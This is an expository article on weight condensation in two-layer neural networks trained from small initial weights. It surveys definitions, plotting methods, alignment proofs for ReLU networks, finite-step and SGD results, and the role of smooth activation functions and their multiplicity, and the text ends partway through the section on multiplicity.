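# Condensation of weights in two-layer neural networks trained from small initialisation

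## What condensation is and how it is measured

In some neural networks, the weights of many hidden neurons start in random directions but come to point the same way during training. This is called condensation. Neurons that share a direction act as one neuron, so a network with hundreds of hidden neurons may end up computing a function that a handful could compute. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) first described the effect in networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. Most of the proofs still concern that setting.

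### The network and its training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as the pixel values of a photograph into an output. A two-layer network has the form

f(x) = a₁ σ(w₁ · x) + a₂ σ(w₂ · x) + … + a_m σ(w_m · x).

Each of the m terms is one hidden neuron, and m is the width of the network. Neuron k multiplies each input number by a separate weight and adds up the products, giving the dot product w_k · x. It then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, and multiplies the result by a number a_k. The vector w_k is the neuron's input weight, and a_k is its output weight. Neurons usually also add a constant, the bias, before applying σ. If every input has an extra 1 at the end, the bias becomes the last entry of w_k and needs no separate symbol.

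Two activation functions come up often in this subject. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the input is a single number, the graph of a ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a kink and slopes on the other, so the graph of the whole network is a broken line with at most one kink per neuron. The other function, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero.

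Training fits the weights to n examples, each an input x_i with a target y_i. The training loss measures the misfit, commonly as half the average squared error, (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)². Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Proofs usually take the limit of an infinitely small learning rate, gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously. Writing e_i for the current error f(x_i) − y_i, neuron k then obeys

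da_k/dt = −(1/n) Σ e_i σ(w_k · x_i)

dw_k/dt = −(a_k/n) Σ e_i σ′(w_k · x_i) x_i.

Every neuron follows the same equations, and only the starting values differ. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses this to explain the basic intuition behind condensation. If the equations have only a few stable points and the network has many neurons, many of the neurons will move towards the same points.

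### Direction, amplitude and merging

An input weight has a length, ‖w_k‖, and a direction, the unit vector w_k/‖w_k‖. Scaling the input of ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so doubling w_k and halving a_k leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes each neuron by its direction and its amplitude, |a_k| ‖w_k‖. Together with the sign of a_k, these determine the neuron's contribution to the output.

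The same property lets neurons merge. Suppose two ReLU neurons share the direction u, with input weights r₁u and r₂u for positive lengths r₁ and r₂. Then

a₁ ReLU(r₁ u · x) + a₂ ReLU(r₂ u · x) = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂) ReLU(u · x).

The right-hand side is a single neuron, called the effective neuron, and the equality holds for every input, including inputs outside the training data. The same reduction works for groups of any size. For example, three neurons with the same direction, output weights 2, 1 and −1, and lengths 0.5, 3 and 1 can be replaced by one neuron with coefficient 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 3. ReLU neurons that point in opposite directions can't be merged this way, because one is zero wherever the other is active.

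This step fails for tanh, because tanh(rt) is not r tanh(t). Near zero, tanh(t) is approximately t − t³/3. The leading terms of two neurons with a shared direction add up just as they do for ReLU, but the cubic terms depend on the cubes of the lengths, and in general no single neuron matches both. For example, replacing tanh(s) + tanh(3s) with 2 tanh(2s) gives an error of about 0.01 per cent at s = 0.01 and about 11 per cent at s = 0.5. Merging tanh neurons is therefore accurate while their weights are small and becomes less accurate as the weights grow. If the input weights agree in length as well as direction, the neurons merge exactly, whatever the activation function. *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this case. The effective neuron keeps the common input weight, and its output weight is the sum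 of the original output weights. For tanh, opposite directions also count as one line, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t) and changing the sign of a_k turns one neuron into the other.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou define condensation loosely, as the tendency of neurons in a layer to form groups with similar outputs. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for networks whose input is a single number. A fixed group of at least two neurons with non-zero amplitude condenses if its angular diameter, the largest angle between any two of its neurons, tends to zero as training time goes to infinity. Different groups may settle on different directions. Because experiments run for a finite time, experimenters report narrow groups and have to judge how narrow is narrow enough.

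### Two pictures of condensation

When the input is a single number, w_k has two entries, a slope and a bias, and its direction is an angle θ. Researchers plot one dot per neuron, with the angle on the horizontal axis and the amplitude on the vertical. The dots are scattered across all angles at the start and form a few columns after condensation. A ReLU neuron has its kink at x = −tan θ, so the neurons in a column all bend the output at the same point and are active on the same side of it. One of the target functions of Xu, Lin and colleagues, 0.2 ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2 ReLU(−x − 1/3), is flat in the middle and rises on either side. A perfectly condensed network that reproduced it would show two columns, at about −18° and −162°.

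The vertical axis differs between papers. Luo and colleagues plot the product |a_k| ‖w_k‖, whereas Xu, Zhang and Zhou plot only the length of the input weight, so a neuron with a long input weight and almost no output weight looks important. Both versions drop the sign of a_k, so two neurons in the same column may partly cancel without the plot showing it. For tanh, the product does not determine a neuron's contribution, so *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) plots the sizes of the input and output weights separately.

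When inputs have more than two dimensions, the direction of an input weight can't be plotted as a single angle. Researchers usually compare pairs of input weights instead, using their cosine similarity, (w_j · w_k)/(‖w_j‖ ‖w_k‖), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. The values for every pair form a square grid, 50 by 50 for one of the two-layer networks of Zhou and colleagues, which can be coloured to make a heatmap. If the neurons are ordered so that members of a group are adjacent, the group appears as a solid block. The colours are not standard. Zhou and colleagues use beige for 1 and navy for −1, while one of the heatmaps in the 2026 overview reverses them. The method works best for vectors with many entries, because random vectors with only two entries often have a cosine close to 1 or −1 by chance.

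A heatmap does not show the amplitude of each neuron. A neuron that contributes almost nothing takes up as much space as one that produces half the output, so a few scattered neurons of low amplitude can make a condensed network look disordered, and a clear block may consist of neurons that hardly affect the function. For example, when Xu, Lin and colleagues trained a ReLU network from small weights, two dominant groups formed, but some live neurons of low amplitude stayed dispersed. On a plot of amplitude against angle, such neurons lie along the bottom, where a reader can discount them. Luo and colleagues restrict their claim to "active" neurons, those with significant amplitude, so their finding depends somewhat on the amplitude cutoff.

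Dead neurons can also be mistaken for neurons that failed to condense. A ReLU neuron is dead when w_k · x_i is negative for every training input. It outputs zero on all of them and gets no gradient from the training loss, so it keeps its random initial direction and looks uncondensed in either picture. Xu, Zhang and Zhou colour dead neurons grey for this reason. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, ignore them after the early phase, reasoning that they have no effect on the function. This is true at the training inputs, but a neuron whose kink lies beyond the last training point can still be non-zero further out, though only with the tiny amplitude it had at the start.

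### Small starting weights and the linear regime

Condensation depends heavily on the size of the initial weights. A change of 0.01 turns a weight vector of length 1 by at most about half a degree, but it can turn one of length 0.0001 to face almost anywhere. Xu, Zhang and Zhou drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001 in one of their ReLU experiments with 100 neurons. When the initial weights are large and the network is wide, it can fit the data with only a slight change to each neuron, so the directions stay scattered and the network behaves like a model with fixed features that is linear in its weights. This is called the linear regime, or lazy training. Luo and colleagues separate the regimes by the distance the input weights travel during training, divided by their initial size. As the width grows, this ratio tends to zero in the linear regime and to infinity in the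 condensed regime, and it stays finite in a critical regime between them. They saw this contrast when they fitted four data points at several initial scales. Training from a small initialisation takes longer, because weights close to zero need time to grow before the network begins to fit the data.

### Names and stages

Condensation has several names in the literature. Maennel and colleagues call it quantisation, because the directions come from a discrete set. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, call it weight clustering, meaning that the weight vectors of a layer gather round a small number of prototypes. Luo and colleagues use the word "condensed" in their phase diagram. Boursier and Flammarion use the term early alignment, and Min and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same phrase in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small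 Initialization*. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use directional convergence, meaning that the weights stay close to zero while their direction settles. Their result covers networks whose output is multiplied by c² when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number c, including two-layer ReLU networks.

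These terms differ slightly in meaning, mainly because they refer to different stages of training. Early alignment and initial condensation both refer to the stage when the neurons turn while still too small to affect the predictions much, so the loss has barely moved. Zhou and colleagues count this stage as over when the loss has fallen to 70 per cent of its starting value. Brutzkus and Globerson's clustering describes the trained network, as does the angular diameter of Xu, Lin and colleagues, which concerns the limit of long training. Condensation early in training does not guarantee condensation at the end. A network whose neurons all share one or two directions can usually fit very little, and Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that the number of groups typically rises as training goes on. The early stage is also not always distinct. Min and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons on images of two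 handwritten digits, starting from weights of about one millionth. They saw two separate phases when they trained both layers, but not when they held the output weights fixed and trained only the input weights.

### The puzzle of too many weights

A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for predicting anything else. Maennel and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons, and about 600 weights, on five points whose heights alternate between 1 and 0. When the initial weights were small, the network usually connected the points with straight lines, whereas larger initial weights led to a more complicated curve.

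Classical statistics supports the pessimistic expectation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that its central theorem ties good prediction to the capacity of a class of functions, meaning how flexibly the class can fit any sample. The error on the training examples is a fair guide to the error on new ones if capacity is limited and the data are plentiful. With excessive capacity, a perfect fit may reflect only noise, and the theorem no longer guarantees good prediction.

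Neural networks have more capacity than they need to fit their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, about 1.2 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network learned 99.3 per cent of them but did no better than chance on new images. With the true labels, it fitted every training image and classified 50.5 per cent of new images correctly. That score is modest for image recognition but five times the rate of guessing, even though the network had enough capacity to memorise random labels.

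Something other than the number of weights must therefore determine which of the many perfect fits training finds. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, point to the training algorithm and its settings, including the initialisation. Condensation is a concrete proposal of this kind. A network may have a million weights, but if its neurons have gathered into ten groups, ten neurons are enough to compute the same function.

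This argument has a gap, because a condensed network is one simple member of a very large class of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem concerns the simplicity of a whole class, and say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of one trained model to its performance on new data. Maennel and colleagues had earlier proved that vanishingly small initial weights leave only finitely many possible functions, whatever the width, but they noted that these functions lack the usual guarantee for every distribution of data. They asked instead whether such functions might come close to the true function when it is smooth.

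## Proofs for ReLU networks: why directions settle before the loss falls

Maennel and colleagues derived their finite list of functions using a simplification that holds only at the start of training. Each neuron contributes a product of two small numbers, so making the initial weights a hundred times smaller makes the network's output ten thousand times smaller. When the weights are tiny, the error f(x_i) − y_i is therefore almost exactly −y_i, and it stays close to that value until some neuron has grown. Until then the neurons barely influence one another, so training splits into m separate problems, one per neuron, with the same equations and different starting points.

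### One neuron on its own

Take a neuron with input weight w and output weight a, and call an input active if w · x_i is positive. With −y_i in place of the error, the gradient flow equations become

da/dt = w · D(w)

dw/dt = a D(w),

where D(w) is (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, summed over the active inputs only. Inactive inputs drop out because ReLU and its slope are both zero there. D(w) points towards active inputs with positive targets and away from active inputs with negative ones. Other losses change little. For the logistic loss, common in classification with labels 1 and −1, D(w) is simply half as long.

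The rate of change of a² − ‖w‖² is 2a (w · D) − 2 w · (a D), which is zero, so this difference keeps its initial value. The same cancellation happens with the true errors in place of −y_i, so the difference stays constant throughout training. If |a| is at least ‖w‖ at the start, a can't change sign, since it could reach zero only if w did too. Because the difference starts tiny, any neuron that grows far beyond its initial size must have |a| and ‖w‖ nearly equal. In many proofs the two start exactly equal, which is called a balanced initialisation.

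Now write w as r u, where r is its length and u its direction. Since u always has length 1, it can only move at right angles to itself. The part of a D(w) that lies along u therefore changes the length, and the rest changes the direction. For a balanced neuron, with s = 1 if a is positive and s = −1 if a is negative, this gives

(1/r) dr/dt = s u · D(u)

du/dt = s (D(u) − (u · D(u)) u).

The length r does not appear in the equation for u, so shrinking every initial weight by a factor of a thousand does not change how fast each neuron turns. In a fixed direction, r grows exponentially, so a neuron that starts a thousand times smaller takes longer to reach a size that affects the loss, and the extra time is proportional to the logarithm of a thousand. If the initial weights are small enough, the neurons therefore finish turning before the loss falls.

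This separation depends on training both layers. If a stays fixed, dw/dt = a D(w) moves w at a steady speed. The neuron turns in a time proportional to its initial length, and the output starts to rise at once instead of after a long period of compound growth. That would explain why Min and colleagues, in the experiment with two handwritten digits, saw separate phases only when they trained both layers. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) gives an alignment time for a pair of neurons that is of the same order as their initial size.

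### The function G and the sectors

The directions follow the slope of a single function, the correlation function

G(u) = u · D(u) = (1/n) Σ y_i ReLU(u · x_i).

G(u) measures how well the output of a neuron pointing along u matches the targets. As long as the set of active inputs stays the same, D is constant and the gradient of G on the unit sphere is D − (u · D) u. The right-hand side of the equation for u is this gradient multiplied by the sign s, so a neuron with positive output weight climbs G and one with negative output weight descends it. If φ is the angle between u and D, G rises or falls at the rate ‖D‖² sin² φ, so the movement stops only when u lies along D, points directly away from it, or has no active inputs left. The neuron's growth rate is s G(u), so neurons that match the targets well grow fastest.

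Each input x_i defines a plane w · x_i = 0 in the space of weight vectors, and the neuron is active on one side of it and inactive on the other. The n planes divide the space into cones, which Maennel and colleagues call sectors. If the input is a single number, so that w is two-dimensional, the planes are n lines through the origin with 2n wedges between them. In general, Maennel and colleagues count at most 3ⁿ sectors, including the boundaries between cones, and for weight vectors with d entries the number grows no faster than nᵈ.

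Within a sector, D is constant and G is linear, so G has at most one stationary point there. On the sphere, a linear function is stationary only at its maximum, along D, and its minimum, along −D, and a sector can't contain both. Many sectors contain neither. A neuron in such a sector moves toward D but crosses into the next sector before reaching it, and D is different there.

Neurons can also come to rest on a boundary. Suppose a neuron with positive output weight is active on an input with a negative target. That input pushes the neuron away until the neuron is inactive on it, and the other inputs may then push the neuron back. Under ordinary gradient descent the neuron zigzags across the boundary, and in the limit of small steps it slides along the boundary. G is also linear when restricted to the boundary, so each boundary adds at most one resting place. The total number of resting places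 is finite and depends on the data, not on the width of the network. Maennel and colleagues call a direction extremal if G has a strict local maximum or minimum there.

There are usually far fewer extremal vectors than sectors. Boursier and Flammarion reviewed earlier papers that follow training from start to finish on particular kinds of data. All of these papers dealt with one or two extremal vectors, except for a study of the XOR function, which had four. Nobody has a general formula for the number. Their later paper, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), shows that G approaches its average over the data distribution as the number of examples grows. For simple target functions this average has only a few critical points, so more data need not mean more directions.

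### A worked example with two inputs

Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both with target 1, and let every neuron start balanced. The inputs lie at angles of 0° and about 53°, so the lines perpendicular to them divide the plane into four sectors.

| Angle of w | Active inputs | D(w) | Angle of D(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −37° | x₁ | (0.5, 0) | 0° |
| −37° to 90° | x₁ and x₂ | (0.8, 0.4) | 27° |
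| 90° to 143° | x₂ | (0.3, 0.4) | 53° |
| 143° to 270° | none | (0, 0) | – |

Suppose a neuron has positive output weight. If it is active on x₁ alone, it turns towards 0° and becomes active on x₂ as well when it passes −37°. If it is active on x₂ alone, it turns towards 53° and becomes active on x₁ as well when it passes 90°. Once it is active on both inputs, it turns towards (0.8, 0.4), which has direction (2, 1)/√5. So every such neuron that is active on at least one input ends up turning towards that direction.

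The precision of the alignment follows from dw/dt = a D. Since D is constant in this sector, training changes only the part of w that lies along D and leaves the sideways part unchanged. The sideways part has length r sin φ, where r is the length of w and φ is the angle between w and D. If r grows a hundredfold, sin φ shrinks a hundredfold, so an error of 60° falls to about 0.5°.

Suppose the neuron starts with |a| = ‖w‖ = 0.0001. ‖w‖ reaches 0.01 at about time 5.5, when the neuron's output on either input is about 0.00009. If it is the only neuron, the loss has fallen by less than 0.02 per cent. The output reaches half the target at about time 10.7. If the neuron starts ten times smaller, its direction is still within 0.5° at time 5.5, but its output doesn't reach half the target until about time 13.3. With more neurons, the loss falls somewhat earlier because their outputs add up.

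Once aligned, the neurons grow together until their sum fits the data. The effective neuron has input weight (1, 0.5) and output weight 1, so it outputs 1 on x₁ and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 on x₂. In this example the neurons already point in the right direction when they begin to grow, but this need not happen in general. If the target for x₂ were 2, the neurons would first gather at 36°, but a single neuron that fits both points has to lie at 60°, so the group would have to turn again while the loss fell.

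Neurons with negative output weight descend G instead. Both targets are positive, so G is never below zero, and it reaches zero only where a neuron is inactive on both inputs. A neuron descending G turns away from 27° until it becomes inactive on one input, then turns away from the other input until it is inactive on that too. It stops at the edge of the dead sector. It also shrinks at the rate G(u) as it turns, but its length doesn't reach zero. A neuron that starts 60° from D, for example, keeps about 58 per cent of its length. The exception is a neuron that starts exactly along D, whose direction stays fixed while its length decays towards zero.

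The sector with no active inputs spans about 127°, so roughly 35 per cent of neurons with random directions are dead at initialisation. If half the output weights are negative, about a third of the neurons remain to fit the data, and they all point in the same direction. When the targets have both signs, G also takes negative values, so neurons with negative output weights can settle at a minimum of G and grow there.

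### The theorems of Maennel and colleagues

Maennel and colleagues used this picture to describe the trained network. For any set J of extremal vectors, they build a small network with one balanced neuron along each vector, multiply its initial weights by λ, and train it with gradient flow until it converges. They call the function it learns, in the limit as λ goes to zero, f_J. There are only finitely many sets J, so there are only finitely many such functions.

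Their Theorem 1 applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer and any number of neurons, whose initial weights are all scaled by λ. As λ goes to zero, the function learned by gradient flow converges to one of the f_J. This holds with probability one when the initial weights are drawn at random. When the inputs lie on a line, every f_J is piecewise linear with at most 2n + 1 kinks.

One can also build each f_J by growing a network one neuron at a time (Theorem 2). The first neuron starts with infinitesimal weights along an extremal vector and trains until convergence. This changes the errors and therefore G, so the next neuron starts along an extremal vector of the new G. Building f_J this way never takes more neurons than J has members.

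A neuron settled along D grows exponentially at the rate ‖D‖, so groups with a larger ‖D‖ reach a useful size sooner, and their lead grows without limit as λ shrinks. Suppose one group grows half as fast as the leader. When the leader has grown from λ to 1, the slower group has reached only √λ, which is 0.01 for λ = 0.0001. The leader can then fit the data with almost no interference from the slower group. But if the slower group grows 90 per cent as fast, it has already reached about 0.4, and the two groups fit the data together. Keeping it to 0.01 would require λ = 10⁻²⁰. Assuming that groups fit the data one at a time is therefore a much stronger idealisation than assuming that neurons align.

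It also implies, as Maennel and colleagues themselves point out, that a network can end up computing a function that needs only a single neuron, which can't fit most data sets. This happens when all the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, not counting the constant 1 for the bias, and all the targets are positive. Only the sector in which every input is active then has an extremal vector. As in the two-input example, every pair of inputs has a positive dot product once the constant is included, so turning towards some of them eventually activates the rest, and every neuron that remains alive joins one group. Boursier and Flammarion later proved, for a family of three-point data sets, that networks of any width can get stuck in this way when training starts from small but finite weights.

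Maennel and colleagues concluded that infinitesimal initialisation is "a bit too strict" as a model of practice. With weights that are merely small, the first phase is shorter, and a few small neurons may remain in every sector when the loss begins to fall. These can grow later, once the errors have changed. The growing network of Theorem 2 can represent this, because each new neuron may start in any sector that has an extremal vector at that moment. It can therefore produce functions other than the f_J.

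The proof is less complete than the theorems suggest. Maennel and colleagues argue for alignment in detail, but they describe the last part of the proof, which follows the network through the rest of training, as a "physicist's proof". There they assume that a standard theorem, which says that solutions of differential equations depend continuously on their starting point, also holds for equations that change abruptly at sector boundaries. They support this assumption with an informal argument about how solutions cross the boundaries.

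### How small the initial weights must be

A result that holds in the limit as λ goes to zero guarantees nothing for any particular λ. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal object that the approximation f ≈ 0 holds only up to a time of order log(1/λ), so a proof has to show that the neurons finish turning before then. They write that the 2018 paper doesn't bound the turning time. Its appendix does, but only for the idealised equations with f exactly zero, and the bound is proportional to the number of sectors, which can be enormous. The appendix gives no threshold for λ.

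Boursier and Flammarion gave a threshold for fairly general data. They set the initial weights to λ/√m times random numbers of ordinary size, with |a| at least ‖w‖ for every neuron, and train by gradient flow. The result covers squared and logistic loss, and both ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero on the negative side. They assume that the examples are independent draws from a continuous distribution, which rules out coincidences such as an extremal vector lying exactly on the edge of its sector. They also assume that G has no saddle points (points where G rises in some directions and falls in others), because a neuron can stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time.

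Let D_max be the largest value of ‖D(w)‖. The fastest possible neuron takes a time of about ln(1/λ)/D_max to grow from size λ to size 1. For any ε below one third and every λ below a threshold, the theorem describes the network after a fraction ε of that time. Until then, each output weight stays within a factor of λ^(−2ε) of its starting value, which keeps the network's output close to zero. At that moment, each neuron that meets a mild starting condition is either dead or aligned with an extremal vector, which is a maximum of G if a is positive and a minimum if a is negative.

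The alignment error is at most a constant times λ raised to the power ε‖D‖/D_max. For the fastest directions and ε = 0.3, this power of λ is about 0.06 when λ is 10⁻⁴ and 0.001 when λ is 10⁻¹⁰. Slower directions have larger errors because their neurons turn more slowly.

The main step of the proof is to show that, while a neuron stays in one sector, q = (w/a) · D obeys dq/dt ≈ ‖D‖² − q². Any solution that starts above −‖D‖ approaches ‖D‖ exponentially fast. Most of the proof deals with the network's output being small but not exactly zero. Boursier and Flammarion have to show that this difference can't push a neuron out of the sector where it has settled.

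The starting condition excludes neurons that point almost directly away from their target, since these turn very slowly at first. Nearly all neurons meet it, but with a fixed cutoff a very wide network will always contain a few that don't. The assumption that there are no saddles is more restrictive. It holds for all data when the weight vectors are two-dimensional, which includes every problem with a single input number and a bias, and for the data in the earlier papers that follow training to the end. It may fail for more complicated data, and Boursier and Flammarion give a second version of the theorem that allows saddles but puts a stricter condition on each neuron.

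Boursier and Flammarion's threshold for λ does not depend on the width, so their theorem holds even for infinitely wide networks. They say that Kumar and Haupt's directional-convergence result does not, because it includes no bound on the initial scale. The threshold does depend on the data, and Boursier and Flammarion leave open how it changes with the number of examples or the dimension.

Min, Mallada and Vidal obtained an explicit dependence by restricting the data. They study classification with labels 1 and −1 and assume that any two inputs with the same label have a positive dot product and any two with different labels have a negative one. They measure the separation by μ, the smallest cosine similarity between any two inputs after each is multiplied by its label. They prove that if the initial weights are balanced and small enough, then within a time of order (log n)/√μ every neuron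 with positive output weight is either dead or active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The same holds for neurons with negative output weight, with the positive and negative examples swapped.

Their argument tracks the inputs on which each neuron is active. Under the separation assumption, once a neuron with positive output weight is active on a positive example, it stays active on it, and once it becomes inactive on a negative example, it stays inactive. Its set of active inputs can therefore change at most n times. When k inputs are active, the next change must happen within a time of order 1/(k√μ), which shrinks as k grows because more active inputs pull the neuron more strongly. Adding up these times gives a sum like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows as log n.

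Min and colleagues' proof that alignment finishes in time requires an initial scale of order (1/√m) exp(−(n/√μ) log n). For 100 examples and μ = 0.25, with the unstated constants set to 1, the exponential is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to store in standard double precision. The bound therefore shows that a sufficient scale exists but is no use for choosing one. In their own experiment with handwritten digits, an initial scale of one millionth was enough, even though the weights were not balanced and the images, with the average image subtracted, satisfied the separation assumption only approximately. The neurons were well aligned after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000.

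The alignment also weakened once the loss began to fall. Min and colleagues suspect this happened because some neurons with positive output weight had to fit a few negative examples too.

Well-separated data speeds up alignment and also limits the number of directions that remain afterwards. If the inputs are instead orthogonal to one another, turning towards one input brings a neuron no closer to any other. A neuron with positive output weight therefore can never become active on a positive example if it was inactive on that example at the start. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves early alignment for orthogonal data, but each neuron turns towards a signed average over its own subset of the inputs, so the network can have many directions after alignment, where well-separated data would leave two.

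### Finite steps, noise and moderate scales

Practitioners take finite steps rather than following gradient flow, usually compute each step from a few randomly chosen examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), and rarely start from weights as small as these theorems require. Finite steps don't keep a² − ‖w‖² exactly constant, and they can carry a neuron over a narrow sector. A single step computed from random examples may also point in a very different direction from a D(w).

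Proofs that handle these complications exist for very simple targets. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) analysed ordinary gradient descent for two ReLU neurons, normally distributed inputs and a linear target. The step size has to shrink only with the logarithm of the initial scale, and the initial scale only has to be below a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. The neurons first align with the target direction and its opposite, then grow, then converge to an exact fit. However, the theorem assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. When Tinaz and colleagues drew the signs at random, the signs matched in about half the runs, and training got stuck only in those runs.

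Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, extended the linear case to any width and to SGD with one example per step. The proof is tractable because the inputs are normally distributed, so D(w), averaged over the whole distribution, is the same vector for every w. There are therefore no sectors to cross and no dead region, and G has one maximum and one minimum. To handle the noise, the proof groups the steps into blocks long enough for the randomness to average out but short enough that the weights barely move. Before the network fits the data, every neuron ends up close to the target direction or its opposite, depending on the sign of its output weight.

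The neurons align because of the path that training takes from small weights, not because fitting the data requires it. With four or more neurons, infinitely many networks reproduce the linear target exactly without their neurons being aligned in this way, and SGD would stay at any of these networks if it started there.

In a run with 1,000 neurons, Tsikouras and colleagues saw the largest angular error first drop below about 3° at step 3,540, while the loss didn't fall below one millionth until step 6,440. Their theorem still has demanding conditions. For a final fit of accuracy ε, the initial weights must be of order ε², so each neuron's amplitude |a| ‖w‖ is of order ε⁴. The learning rate must be of order ε³ or smaller and must also shrink as the inverse square of the dimension. They list larger initial scales and richer targets as open problems.

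For data that do have sectors, Boursier and Flammarion credit Margalit Glasgow's 2024 study of XOR with bounding the gap between SGD and gradient flow during early alignment. No comparable result covers their general setting.

Moderate initial weights are even harder to analyse, because the loss starts to fall while the neurons are still turning, which changes G. Tinaz and colleagues also trained a four-neuron network on the linear target, apparently from a standard initial scale. No single neuron aligned with the target, but the sum of the neurons with positive output weights did, as did the sum of those with negative output weights. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that an intermediate scale is best in practice, because very small initial weights can stop a network from fitting its data and large ones can harm its predictions. They also consider this range harder to analyse than either extreme.

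## Proofs and tests for smooth activations: how many directions appear

ReLU networks can have many directions because ReLU has a kink at zero. A small change in a neuron's direction can switch an input on or off, which changes the vector D(w) that steers the neuron. An activation function that is smooth at zero has no such switch. Tiny weights keep w · x_i close to zero for every input, and the function is nearly linear there. At z = 0.01, for example, tanh(z) differs from z by about 0.003 per cent.

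While the weights are tiny, a tanh neuron therefore contributes almost exactly a (w · x), and the errors are still close to −y_i. The gradient flow equations become

da/dt = w · v

dw/dt = a v, where v = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

These equations have the same form as those for ReLU, but the sum now runs over all the inputs, so v is the same for every neuron. Tsikouras and colleagues assumed normally distributed inputs to get a single vector for ReLU, whereas here the activation function gives a single vector for any data.

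### One line with two orientations

These equations have an exact solution. Let q be the component of w along v. Then a + q grows in proportion to e^(‖v‖t), a − q shrinks in proportion to e^(−‖v‖t), and the component of w perpendicular to v stays constant. After a while a and q are nearly equal, and both are far larger than the perpendicular component. The neuron ends up pointing along v with a positive output weight if a + q was positive at the start, and along −v with a negative output weight if it was negative. In both cases the neuron adds a positive multiple of v · x to the output, so the network at first computes a multiple of one linear function.

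Here no neuron is dead, and an output weight may change sign during training. The ReLU theorems usually exclude such sign changes by requiring |a| to be at least ‖w‖.

For the two inputs of the earlier ReLU example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), v points at 27° when both targets are 1. Some tanh neurons gather there, as the ReLU neurons with positive output weights did, and the rest gather at the opposite angle, −153°, instead of dying. If the second target is −1, the tanh neurons gather at −63° and 117°, still on one line. The ReLU neurons that stay alive gather at −37° if their output weight is positive and at 90° if it is negative. Those two directions don't form a line, and each is at a right angle to one of the inputs. Each ReLU group can therefore fit one example without disturbing the other, whereas the tanh network has to start with a single linear function.

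The argument holds only if v is non-zero. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the targets are 1, −2 and 1. The targets average zero and have no linear trend, so v is zero and the leading-order equations single out no direction.

### How small the weights must be

The same solution gives a rough estimate of how small the initial weights must be for condensation. Suppose all the weights start at about size β. Ignoring constants, the m neurons produce a total output of about mβ² e^(2‖v‖t), which reaches the size of the targets once each neuron has grown by a factor of 1/(β√m). The part of each input weight vector perpendicular to the line is still about β, so the typical angle between a neuron and the line is about β√m radians. With 100 neurons and β = 0.0001, that is about a twentieth of a degree. With β = 0.1, the neurons have no time to align before the loss falls.

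If input and output weights start at different scales, two conditions replace this one. The input weights must be much smaller than 1/√m, and the product of the two scales must be much smaller than 1/m. Luo and colleagues proved that the condensed regime of wide ReLU networks has the same boundaries.

*Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends that diagram from ReLU to a wide class of smooth activation functions. The extended diagram maps the regimes of training against the initialisation settings, and the paper works out how small initial weights produce condensation at the start. According to Xu and colleagues, it also estimates how long initial condensation takes. In the rough calculation above, the loss falls after a time of about ln(1/(β√m))/‖v‖.

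A convenient measure of a whole network's alignment is the share of its input weights' total squared length that lies along v. This share averages one sixth for random weights with five inputs and a bias, and approaches 1 as the network condenses. Like the plots of amplitude against angle, it places little emphasis on neurons with very small input weights.

### Multiplicity and the count of directions

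The linear approximation fails if the activation function is flat at zero. Zhou and colleagues classify activation functions by their multiplicity p, the order of the lowest derivative that is nonzero at zero. If p = 2, for instance, the slope at zero is zero but the curvature is not. Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU and Swish all have p = 1, while x tanh(x) has p = 2 and x² tanh(x) has p = 3. ReLU has no multiplicity because it has no derivative at zero.

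GELU and softplus are grouped with tanh, although they resemble ReLU over a large range of inputs, because the classification only describes what happens while w · x_i is small compared with the width of the bend. A ReLU whose kink has been rounded off over a width of 0.001 also has p = 1, but its neurons follow the single vector v only while w · x_i stays well below 0.001.

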